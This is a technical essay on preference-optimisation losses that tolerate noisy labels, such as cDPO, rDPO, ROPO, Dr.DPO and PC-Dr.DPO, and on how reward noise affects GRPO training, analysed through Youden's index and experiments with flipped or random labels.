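Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It uses label smoothing, which treats each label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ instead of certainly right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w).$$

CREAM's loss has the same form as cDPO's, but CREAM calculates the mixing weight from the disagreement between model versions, while cDPO lets the user choose it. The weight on a pair becomes $1-\nu-\varepsilon$, which is negative when $\nu$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$.

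Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the smoothed loss is biased: averaged over random flips, it does not equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Their method, rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

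Suppose the policy gives the correct order an 80% chance. The DPO loss is 0.22 with the right label and 1.61 with the wrong one. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rDPO loss is 0.05 with the right label and 1.78 with the wrong one. If one label in ten is wrong, the rDPO loss averages 0.22, the same as the DPO loss with the right label.

The two losses look more alike in terms of the margin, $m = \beta u(y_w) - \beta u(y_l)$. Reversing a label adds exactly $m$ to the DPO loss, so

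$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \varepsilon m, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\, m.$$

cDPO penalises a wide margin, while rDPO rewards one. The weight in rDPO is $1-\nu+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is higher than DPO's on every pair, including the wrongly labelled ones. The correction works only on average, because right labels outnumber wrong ones. On a single pair, the rDPO loss has no minimum and falls without limit as the margin grows. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming bounded parameters.

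Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels to reach the same accuracy. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. The proofs assume that the trainer knows $\varepsilon$. In their experiments on real preference data, Chowdhury and colleagues tried several values and kept the best.

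### Limiting the influence of disputed pairs: ROPO and Dr.DPO

ROPO does not need a flip rate. Its loss adds a second term to DPO's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ROPO}} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,(1-\nu)\right],$$

which gives each pair the weight $\frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}(1-\nu)(1+\alpha\nu)$. At $\alpha = 14$, the value that Liang, Chen and colleagues used, the weight peaks at 1 when $\nu = 0.46$. It then falls to 0.25 as the policy becomes certain that the label is wrong, which is where DPO's weight is largest.

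The added term is useful because it is bounded and linear in $\nu$. Let $\nu_c$ be the probability that the policy gives to the correct order. If labels flip at random with probability $\varepsilon$, the average of the term is

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\nu_c) + \varepsilon\,\nu_c = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(1-\nu_c).$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below 1/2, the policy that minimises this average also minimises the term on clean labels, so nobody has to know $\varepsilon$. But the best policy under this term alone treats every preference as certain, even when people split 60 to 40. Liang, Chen and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly to reduce this overconfidence.

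ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the largest losses. To make up for the discarded prompts, it samples new responses from the policy and treats the original responses as better than the new ones. That assumption is reasonable when the originals come from people or stronger models, but not in self-training, where the originals come from the policy too.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, take a different route to a similar loss. Their Dr.DPO (distributionally robustifying DPO) replaces the average of the pair losses with

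$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\left[\nu^{1/\beta'}\right],$$

where $\beta'$ is a temperature with a default value of 1. The weight on a pair is $(1-\nu)$ times $\nu^{1/\beta'}/\mathbb{E}[\nu^{1/\beta'}]$, so pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled count for more. In Wu and colleagues' example, one pair has $\log \nu = -0.1$ and the other, with a reversed label, has $\log \nu = -1.0$. At $\beta' = 0.1$, the reweighting factors are about 2 and 0.

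Dr.DPO's name is somewhat misleading. Its objective maximises the log-likelihood over possible reweightings of the data, so it selects the most favourable one, which makes the loss tolerant of flipped labels. Wu and colleagues describe the method as distributionally robust optimisation, but that normally trains a model against the least favourable reweighting, within some limit.

At $\beta' = 1$, Dr.DPO is also nearly the same as ROPO's added term. Minimising $-\log \mathbb{E}[\nu]$ over a dataset gives the same policy as minimising $\mathbb{E}[1-\nu]$, so Dr.DPO tolerates random flips for the same reason as ROPO's term. The two methods differ in practice because Dr.DPO averages over each batch and ROPO keeps part of the DPO loss.

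A later method, DPO-PRO, applies robustness only to the label. Its loss penalises overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the prompts and responses usually come from a well-understood process, particularly when the current policy keeps generating new responses. Its abstract describes earlier distributionally robust methods as excessively conservative.

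### The gradient weights side by side

The table compares a pair where the policy's preference matches the label ($\nu = 0.8$) with one where it does not ($\nu = 0.2$). For Dr.DPO, these two pairs make up the whole batch.

| Loss | Agreed pair | Disputed pair | Disputed ÷ agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7.0 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.33 | 0.93 | 2.8 |
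| ROPO, $\alpha = 14$ | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.2 |
| Dr.DPO, $\beta' = 1$ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Dr.DPO, $\beta' = 0.5$ | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Label smoothing makes the disputed pair relatively more influential, because it subtracts the same amount from both weights. It protects against wrong labels by keeping the policy from becoming too confident in any label. Only Dr.DPO with a temperature $\beta'$ below 1 gives the disputed pair less weight than the agreed one. In this example, the ratio of the disputed pair's weight to the agreed pair's is $4^{1-1/\beta'}$.

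The table also shows why rDPO can raise every weight and still be correct on average. Suppose the policy gives the correct order an 80% chance and one label in ten is wrong. With clean labels, DPO's average push towards the correct order would be 0.20. With the wrong labels included, it falls to $0.9 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.10$. The average push is only 0.02 for cDPO, but for rDPO it is exactly 0.20, the same as for DPO with clean labels.

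### Tests with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the preference labels. The average reward from a sentiment classifier was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. The rDPO result matched that of DPO trained on clean labels.

Later comparisons were less favourable to rDPO. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's collection of about 170,000 dialogues between people and assistants. They measured accuracy, the share of test pairs that the trained policy's implicit rewards rank correctly, and win rate, how often GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred one.

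| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr.DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr.DPO did best in every column, but its accuracy advantage over DPO was already 2.6 points without added label flips and grew only to 3.6 with them. Wu and colleagues take the 2.6-point advantage as a sign that the original dataset contains wrong labels. That is plausible, but the loss might also help for reasons unrelated to noise. The win rates are harder to interpret because reversing 40% of the labels apparently improved the models trained with rDPO and Dr.DPO.

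Liang, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with two seven-billion-parameter models on three datasets. Without added flips, rDPO had a lower win rate than DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was higher than DPO's in all six, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. They chose rDPO's $\varepsilon$ separately for each dataset and flip rate. At the same 40% flip rate, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 3.4 points, while DPO's fell by 4 to 22.

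Their results for cDPO are unreliable. Their printed formula gives a weight of $\varepsilon$ to the labelled order and $1-\varepsilon$ to the reverse, which would train the model to prefer the response labelled worse. The PyTorch library's code assigns the weights correctly. The error may be only in the paper, but if the experiments used the printed formula, cDPO's poor scores are not evidence against it.

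Most of ROPO's gain in robustness seems to come from its altered loss, although Liang, Chen and colleagues call filtering out suspect pairs their most effective component. On one dataset with 40% of labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate was 82.7% with DPO and 86.3% with the altered loss. Discarding suspect pairs raised it to 88.1%, and replacing them with new samples gave 87.7%. With no added flips, the altered loss alone did slightly worse than DPO, at 89.2% against 90.6%.

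In all of these tests, the added errors were random label flips, the case the theory covers. On Genius's self-labelled pairs, ROPO did no better than DPO.

### ScPO: weighting pairs by the vote

When a vote supplies the label, its margin is available as a measure of reliability. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, sample eight responses to each problem. A response with the most common answer becomes $y_w$ and one with the least common answer becomes $y_l$. Their loss, ScPO, is

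$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ScPO}} = w(x)\left[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{V(y_w) - V(y_l)}{k}.$$

Here $V(y)$ is the number of votes for the answer in response $y$, $k$ is the number of responses and $|y_w|$ is the length of the preferred response. The second term in the bracket, with $\alpha = 1$, directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Unlike the weights in ROPO and Dr.DPO, $w(x)$ depends on the votes and stays fixed during the update.

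Suppose the correct answer is 621. If five of eight rollouts end in 621, two in 631 and one in 721, the preference pair has 621 as the chosen answer and 721 as the rejected one, with a weight of 0.5. If 631 instead leads with four votes to three for 621 and one for 721, the chosen answer is 631 and the rejected one is still 721, with a weight of 0.375. Training on this pair promotes a wrong answer, but it doesn't directly train against 621, whereas a majority-vote reward in GRPO would. The weight doesn't protect the correct answer when the policy is consistently wrong. With seven votes for 631 and one for 621, the rejected answer is 621 and the weight is 0.75.

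*VPO* (2024) uses human raters' vote counts for a form of label smoothing that varies between pairs. The more lopsided the vote, the wider the target margin. ScPO, by contrast, only scales each pair's loss, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, even when the vote is close.

Prasad and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on grade-school problems without using the answers to label the pairs. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41.2% to 61.0% after one round and 63.9% after two. A comparable method with an answer key reached 64.3%, and training on pairs chosen by an external reward model reached 50.1%. On the harder MATH problems, ScPO raised accuracy by 5.3 points. The weighted loss did better than an unweighted one.

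ScPO still relied on some labels. Prasad and colleagues kept only problems where the leading answer had at least half of the votes, and raised that threshold to 70% for GSM8K and 60% for MATH in the second round. They chose the initial threshold and when to stop training by measuring accuracy on problems with known answers.

### PC-Dr.DPO: a temperature for each prompt

Dr.DPO uses one temperature for all pairs, although a vote is much less stable on some prompts than on others. Wang and colleagues therefore propose prompt-conditional Dr.DPO, or PC-Dr.DPO, which sets a separate temperature for each prompt. At each step, the current policy writes 32 rollouts per prompt, and the trainer forms eight pairs from them, each preferring a rollout that gives the pseudo-label. The loss for prompt $x$ is

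$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\beta'_x \log\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nu_i^{1/\beta'_x}\right], \qquad \beta'_x = 2\,\kappa(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\kappa(x)$ is the share of rollouts that give the modal (most frequent) answer. Within the prompt, pair $i$ gets the normalised weight $\bar w_i = \nu_i^{1/\beta'_x}/\sum_j \nu_j^{1/\beta'_x}$, and its push on the policy is proportional to $\bar w_i(1-\nu_i)$.

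A weak majority lowers the temperature $\beta'_x$, which moves weight towards pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled. Those pairs have a small $1-\nu_i$, so the update becomes smaller. Wang and colleagues prove that the gradient's size is at most $\beta G A$, where $\beta$ is the usual DPO setting, $G$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradient of any pair's difference in log-ratios, and $A = \sum_i \bar w_i(1-\nu_i)$. Lowering $\beta'_x$ never raises $A$.

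The table shows this calculation for a prompt with one agreed pair ($\nu = 0.8$) and one disputed pair ($\nu = 0.2$). With a plain average of the DPO losses, each pair would have a weight of 0.5, and $A$ would be 0.50.

| Share giving the modal answer | Temperature $\beta'_x$ | Weight, agreed pair | Weight, disputed pair | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
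| 90% | 1.8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The actual effect is probably milder. The reference model is the policy from the previous step, so the two are identical at the first gradient step of each update. Every pair then has $\nu = 0.5$, so all the weights are equal and the temperature has no effect until the policy moves. Even then, at $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 2 between the log-ratios raises $\nu$ only to 0.55.

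Normalising the weights within each prompt also limits what they can correct, because all eight pairs share one pseudo-label. If there are only two possible answers and the label is wrong, all eight pairs are wrong, and moving weight among them cannot help. With more possible answers, it can help, because some pairs may not train against the correct answer. For example, if the correct answer is 621 and the pseudo-label is 631, a pair that rejects 621 trains against the correct answer, but a pair that rejects 721 does not.

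Wang and colleagues also replace the vote count with a score when they choose the pseudo-label. Each rollout's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the previous one. They add up the scores of the rollouts that give the same answer and select the answer with the highest total. An answer with few votes can therefore be selected if the last update made its rollouts more probable. They use plain vote counts only at the first step.

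The trainer uses a cache to preserve correct solutions that the policy might otherwise lose. If all 32 rollouts for a prompt agree, the trainer can't form a pair, so it saves the rollouts. If a later label for that prompt differs from the saved answer, the trainer discards the new pairs and instead raises the probability of the saved rollouts. But if the rollouts once agreed on 631, the trainer will also discard pairs based on a later majority for 621.

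### Results on five models

Wang and colleagues tested PC-Dr.DPO on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. The six benchmarks were AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500, the Diamond subset of GPQA and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. Each model trained on the test questions without their answers. The baselines were RENT, TTRL and Co-Reward, which rewards agreement between answers to different versions of a question.

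PC-Dr.DPO beat the best baseline in 18 of the 30 settings and tied with it in six, though in two of those ties every method's training collapsed. Its training collapsed in two settings overall, compared with three each for TTRL and Co-Reward and 11 for RENT. PC-Dr.DPO improved on the untrained model in 27 settings, while TTRL did so in 23.

The benefit was largest on MMLU-Pro, where TTRL sometimes ruined the model.

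| Model | MATH-500: before | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO | MMLU-Pro: before | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 39.5% | 10.9% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% | 77.9% | 78.2% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% | 57.4% | 58.4% | 43.5% | collapsed | 45.8% |

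PC-Dr.DPO beat TTRL by an average of only one point on MATH-500. Small differences on AIME mean little, since each year's test has 30 problems. Most of the trained models' AIME scores are exact multiples of 1/30, even though each score averages 32 attempts per problem. This suggests that the models had become almost deterministic, solving each problem either on every attempt or on none.

None of the baselines uses DPO, cDPO, rDPO, ROPO or ordinary Dr.DPO, the losses most similar to this one. The results therefore can't separate the effect of the prompt-specific temperature from the effect of switching from GRPO to preference pairs, though the ablations on Qwen2.5-3B help somewhat.

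| Qwen2.5-3B | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3% | 63.5% |
| TTRL | 44.8% | 70.9% |
| PC-Dr.DPO, constant temperature | 42.0% | 72.3% |
| PC-Dr.DPO, label chosen by vote count | 44.6% | 71.4% |
| PC-Dr.DPO | 45.8% | 73.3% |

When the label is chosen by vote count, PC-Dr.DPO does about as well as TTRL, so much of its advantage on these two benchmarks depends on the score-based labels. Varying the temperature seems to help too, but the test replaced the varying temperature with a constant of 2, its upper limit, which also raised the average. A constant equal to the average of the varying values would have shown whether adapting the temperature to each prompt matters.

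In a separate test on MATH-500, removing the cache lowered Llama's accuracy from 58.4% to 56.3%, which is below TTRL's 57.4%. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for any of these comparisons, and differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

### Errors that the policy already holds

Giving more weight to pairs where the policy agrees with the label assumes that the policy is more likely to be right when the two conflict. This is often true when labels are flipped at random, because the policy learns the pattern in the rest of the data, which the flipped labels contradict. $\nu$ then falls for the flipped pairs, and ROPO and Dr.DPO reduce their influence.

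Population-majority bias causes systematic labelling errors. If the policy usually ends in 631, most votes on that prompt will favour 631. With a fixed reference model, each update then raises $\nu$ for pairs labelled with 631 preferred to 621. When an unusual sample produces the correct label, it looks like a flip, and the loss reduces its weight.

The formula behind ROPO's tolerance shows the same failure. When labels come from a vote between two answers, the flip rate on a prompt is the probability $U$ that the vote is wrong, so the added term averages $U + (1-2U)(1-\nu_c)$. If $U$ exceeds 1/2, the factor $1-2U$ is negative, and minimising the term trains the policy towards the wrong answer. More rollouts make this worse. When the correct answer has probability 0.4, the factor is −0.37 with five rollouts and −0.96 with 101.

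cDPO and rDPO have an additional difficulty, because no one can estimate $\varepsilon$ from self-generated labels alone. Holding out some pairs to tune it would only reveal which value best predicts the policy's own votes. Nor would knowing the average error rate be enough. In the earlier example where 101 rollouts left 30.8% of labels wrong, almost all the wrong labels were on the 30% of prompts where the policy favoured the wrong answer. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.308$ in rDPO adds 0.80 to the weight of every pair, so the policy moves faster towards the wrong answer on those prompts. *RE-PO* criticises preference training more generally for assuming that all labels are equally reliable.

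PC-Dr.DPO varies its caution from prompt to prompt, but it becomes less cautious as agreement rises, even when the agreed answer is wrong. In the AIME 2025 run that ended in near-total agreement on wrong answers, the temperature therefore rose towards 2, its least cautious setting, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

Correcting this kind of error takes information from outside the policy. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the rewards of a separate reward model, or of a family of plausible ones, instead of fitting the labels directly. This method did better than DPO on biased preference data and about as well on unbiased data. But it "requires having a reliable reward model", and a reward model trained only on the policy's own votes would learn the same bias.

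## How much reward noise can reinforcement learning tolerate?

Robust preference losses limit the damage from a wrong label by changing how much each pair counts. GRPO receives only a numerical reward for each rollout, so it has no pairs to reweight, yet several experiments found that it improves a model even when many of those rewards are wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which a single number determines whether errors in the reward only slow training or change its outcome.

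### Youden's index

Suppose a grader gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. Its false-negative rate $\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$ is the probability that a correct rollout gets 0, and its false-positive rate $\delta_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the probability that a wrong rollout gets 1. The true-positive rate (TPR) is $1-\delta_{\mathrm{FN}}$. Youden's index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (FPR):

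$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = 1 - \delta_{\mathrm{FN}} - \delta_{\mathrm{FP}}.$$

A perfect grader has $J = 1$. A grader that rewards correct and wrong rollouts equally often has $J = 0$, and one that rewards wrong rollouts more often than correct ones has a negative $J$. This $J$ is not the training objective $J(\theta)$.

Reward accuracy can be high even when $J$ is 0. If 90% of rollouts are wrong, a grader that gives every rollout a reward of 0 is 90% accurate, but the model learns nothing from it.

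### The law of motion

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly, and let a single parameter $z$ control it through $p = \sigma(z)$. The derivative of a rollout's log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if the rollout is wrong and $-p$ if it is correct. Write $A_c$ and $A_w$ for the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts. The expected policy-gradient step in $z$ is then proportional to

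$$p\,(1-p)\,A_w - (1-p)\,p\,A_c = -p(1-p)\,(A_c - A_w).$$

A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,(A_c - A_w).$$

Noise enters through the gap between the two advantages. Correct rollouts earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, a difference of $J$. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both, which leaves the difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $s(p)$. The law of motion is therefore

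$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad s(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \mathrm{TPR} - J p,$$

where $q$ is the average reward.

Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$, the probability of a wrong answer, rises or falls. If $J$ is above zero, $p$ falls towards zero, however noisy the rewards are. If $J$ is zero, $p$ has no tendency to change, and if $J$ is below zero, $p$ rises towards one. The law also implies that $p$ does not change when it equals one, because training cannot reinforce a correct answer that the policy never produces.

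Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive $J$ changes how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome, and estimate that a grader with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. (Their formula for the ratio of speeds contains $1/J$, but by the law of motion the speed grows with $J$.) The estimate holds only while the policy is wrong about half of the time. If both of the grader's error rates are 25%, so that $J = 0.5$, and the share of wrong answers $p$ starts at 50%, the law of motion implies that $p$ takes about 2.4 times as long to reach 10% as it would with a perfect grader, and 4.9 times as long to reach 1%. With a perfect grader, the rewards become nearly identical as wrong answers become rare, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the remaining signal. With a noisy grader, false negatives keep the standard deviation large, so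 the last errors disappear slowly.

Noise can also change the outcome if the objective includes a penalty for drifting from the reference model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the policy then settles at a lower accuracy with noisy rewards than with clean ones. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the final accuracy $a$ in their model satisfies

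$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = \log\frac{a_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-a_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\, s},$$

where $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's accuracy and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $a_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.5$, error rates of 25% and $\beta = 1$, the policy settles at about 74%, while a perfect grader would take it close to 100%. At $\beta = 0.1$, both graders take it close to 100%. The loss is therefore serious only when the penalty is strong or $J$ is close to zero.

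### Training on deliberately corrupted rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran each program against unit tests and flipped the resulting reward at random, with chosen probabilities for correct and wrong programs. Training covered 10,239 problems with eight rollouts each and no drift penalty. The table gives accuracy on 594 other problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. The untrained model scored about 12.8%.

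| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. It is still unclear whether noise affects the final accuracy, because the runs ended six points apart and Rad and colleagues do not claim that the runs would have converged.

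Accuracy at $J = -0.1$ also fell much faster than the law of motion predicts. According to the law, it should at first fall less than a third as fast as it rises in the run with only false positives. That run gained 1.8 points, while the run at $J = -0.1$ lost 12.6. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model wrote longer responses, which earned zero when they exceeded the length limit, and that these extra false negatives lowered $J$ further.

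The two runs at $J = 0.3$ suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Early training explains this difference better than late training. At 12.8% accuracy, a grader with only false negatives gives few rewards, so their standard deviation is 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the grader with only false positives. The first grader's $J/s$ is therefore 2.3 times as large, and the model should learn faster from it. Rad and colleagues instead connect the difference to their result on late training, but that result implies the opposite, since false negatives slow the final stage.

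### When most rewards are right but the vote misleads

In this experiment, chance decided which rewards were wrong. In a majority vote, all the errors on a prompt come from one wrong label. If the winning answer is correct, every rollout gets the right reward and $J = 1$. If the winning answer is wrong, every correct rollout gets 0, so the true-positive rate is zero and

$$J = -\,\frac{\text{votes for the winning answer}}{\text{number of wrong rollouts}}.$$

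Suppose ten rollouts for 563 + 247 − 189 contain the correct answer 621 twice, 631 three times and five other wrong answers once each.

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward by vote | Is the reward right? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 621 (correct) | 2 | 0 | No | −0.65 |
| 631 | 3 | 1 | No | +1.53 |
| Five other wrong answers | 5 | 0 | Yes | −0.65 |

Half of the rewards are right, but $J = 0 - 3/8 = -0.375$. The update makes 631 more likely and 621 less likely. If the policy's probabilities match these shares and each answer has its own adjustable score, a small step lowers the log-probability of 621 about 1.5 times as much as it lowers that of each answer that appeared once.

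The five right rewards are lucky, because the label is wrong but differs from those five wrong answers, so they correctly get 0. Lucky rewards are one explanation for how TTRL can work with poor labels, and they can be very common. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the same vote, but instead of updating the model, they tell it in the prompt whether its answer matched the majority. On AIME 2024, the majority label was reportedly right for only 16.56% of problems, while 71.71% of the rewards were right.

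These figures are less reassuring than they look. When a problem's label is right, all its rewards are right. If every problem had the same number of rollouts, about 66% of the rewards on problems with wrong labels must have been right. On these problems, every right reward was a zero for a wrong answer, and no correct solution earned a reward.

High reward accuracy on such problems mainly means that the wrong answers are scattered. If one of 100 rollouts is correct, two share a wrong answer, and the other 97 each give a different wrong answer, the vote's reward accuracy is 97%. $J$ is −0.02, so training still pushes the model away from the correct answer, though more weakly than in the ten-rollout example.

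If no rollout is correct, the true-positive rate is undefined and the update doesn't directly penalise the correct answer. This is probably common when a small model attempts competition problems. The update still raises the probability of one wrong answer, which may make the correct one harder to find later.

The law of motion treats each prompt separately, so it can't explain how a model improves on a prompt whose own label is wrong. That improvement has to come from other prompts, through the parameters they share. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong votes can still produce a largely correct update, which is evidence that this happens.

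### The dispute over wrong labels

Earlier studies suggested that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) took a majority vote on each training problem, kept only the problems where the majority was wrong, and rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for giving those wrong answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 when it was trained with an answer key. Lv and colleagues (2025) reported that a model improved even when they flipped 40% of the rewards at random.

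Rad and colleagues' theory predicts the second result, because random flips at a 40% rate leave $J$ at 0.2. The first result is harder to explain, because $J$ is negative on every training prompt where one rollout is correct and another matches the wrong label.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that eight of a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with that list, and used GPT-5 to judge the labels that still appeared wrong. They then checked samples by hand and found no errors in the last 100. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769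 problems with wrong labels.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on these problems and compared it with a model trained on correct labels. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. The appendix lists these gaps as 8.6, 11.4 and 8.9 points. The gap grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Like Shao and colleagues, Zhu and Kang found that a model trained entirely on wrong labels beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, a format reward produced a gain of 13.8 points, about ten less than wrong labels did. That gap was the evidence that wrong labels teach anything beyond formatting,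 and it disappears with the re-verified data.

With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model, by up to 6.1 points. Its AIME solutions averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct labels. It also earned an average reward 149% higher during training, because the labels were answers the model already tended to give. A majority vote produces the same labels when it is wrong, so this experiment is more relevant to self-estimated rewards than experiments with random flips.

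Random labels did even more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random integer from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Most of these labels should be inactive in Yang and colleagues' sense, because the model rarely produces the required number. The damage may come from the exceptions, which GRPO greatly magnifies. If just one of 16 rollouts happens to match the label, its advantage is +3.87, far larger than that of any single solution in a group where half are right.

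Changing the algorithm did not solve the problem. Zhu and Kang trained five variants of GRPO with half of the labels wrong. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on all benchmarks, and all five remained 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. One of the variants, PGFC, corrects the gradient for known error rates, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rates.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses with ordinary human errors. They took 600 examples of translating questions into database queries from a dataset called BIRD, and corrected the mistakes they found in 372 of them. All five open models they trained, which ranged from 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones, by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

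### Gains from random rewards

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned by coin flip. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| Wrong majority answers | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Required format | 13.8 |

A coin-flip reward has $J = 0$, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no systematic change. However, their derivation leaves out clipping because its effect is negligible for small enough steps. Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper.

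With random rewards, positive and negative advantages normally cancel. But once a token's probability has fallen below the clipping range, GRPO's clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. Above the range, it does the opposite. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. A clipping range of 20% puts the upper limit at 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and the token tends to become more probable. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects balance. Random rewards therefore reinforce what the model already does with high probability. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy no longer improved consistently and instead rose or fell by chance from run to run.

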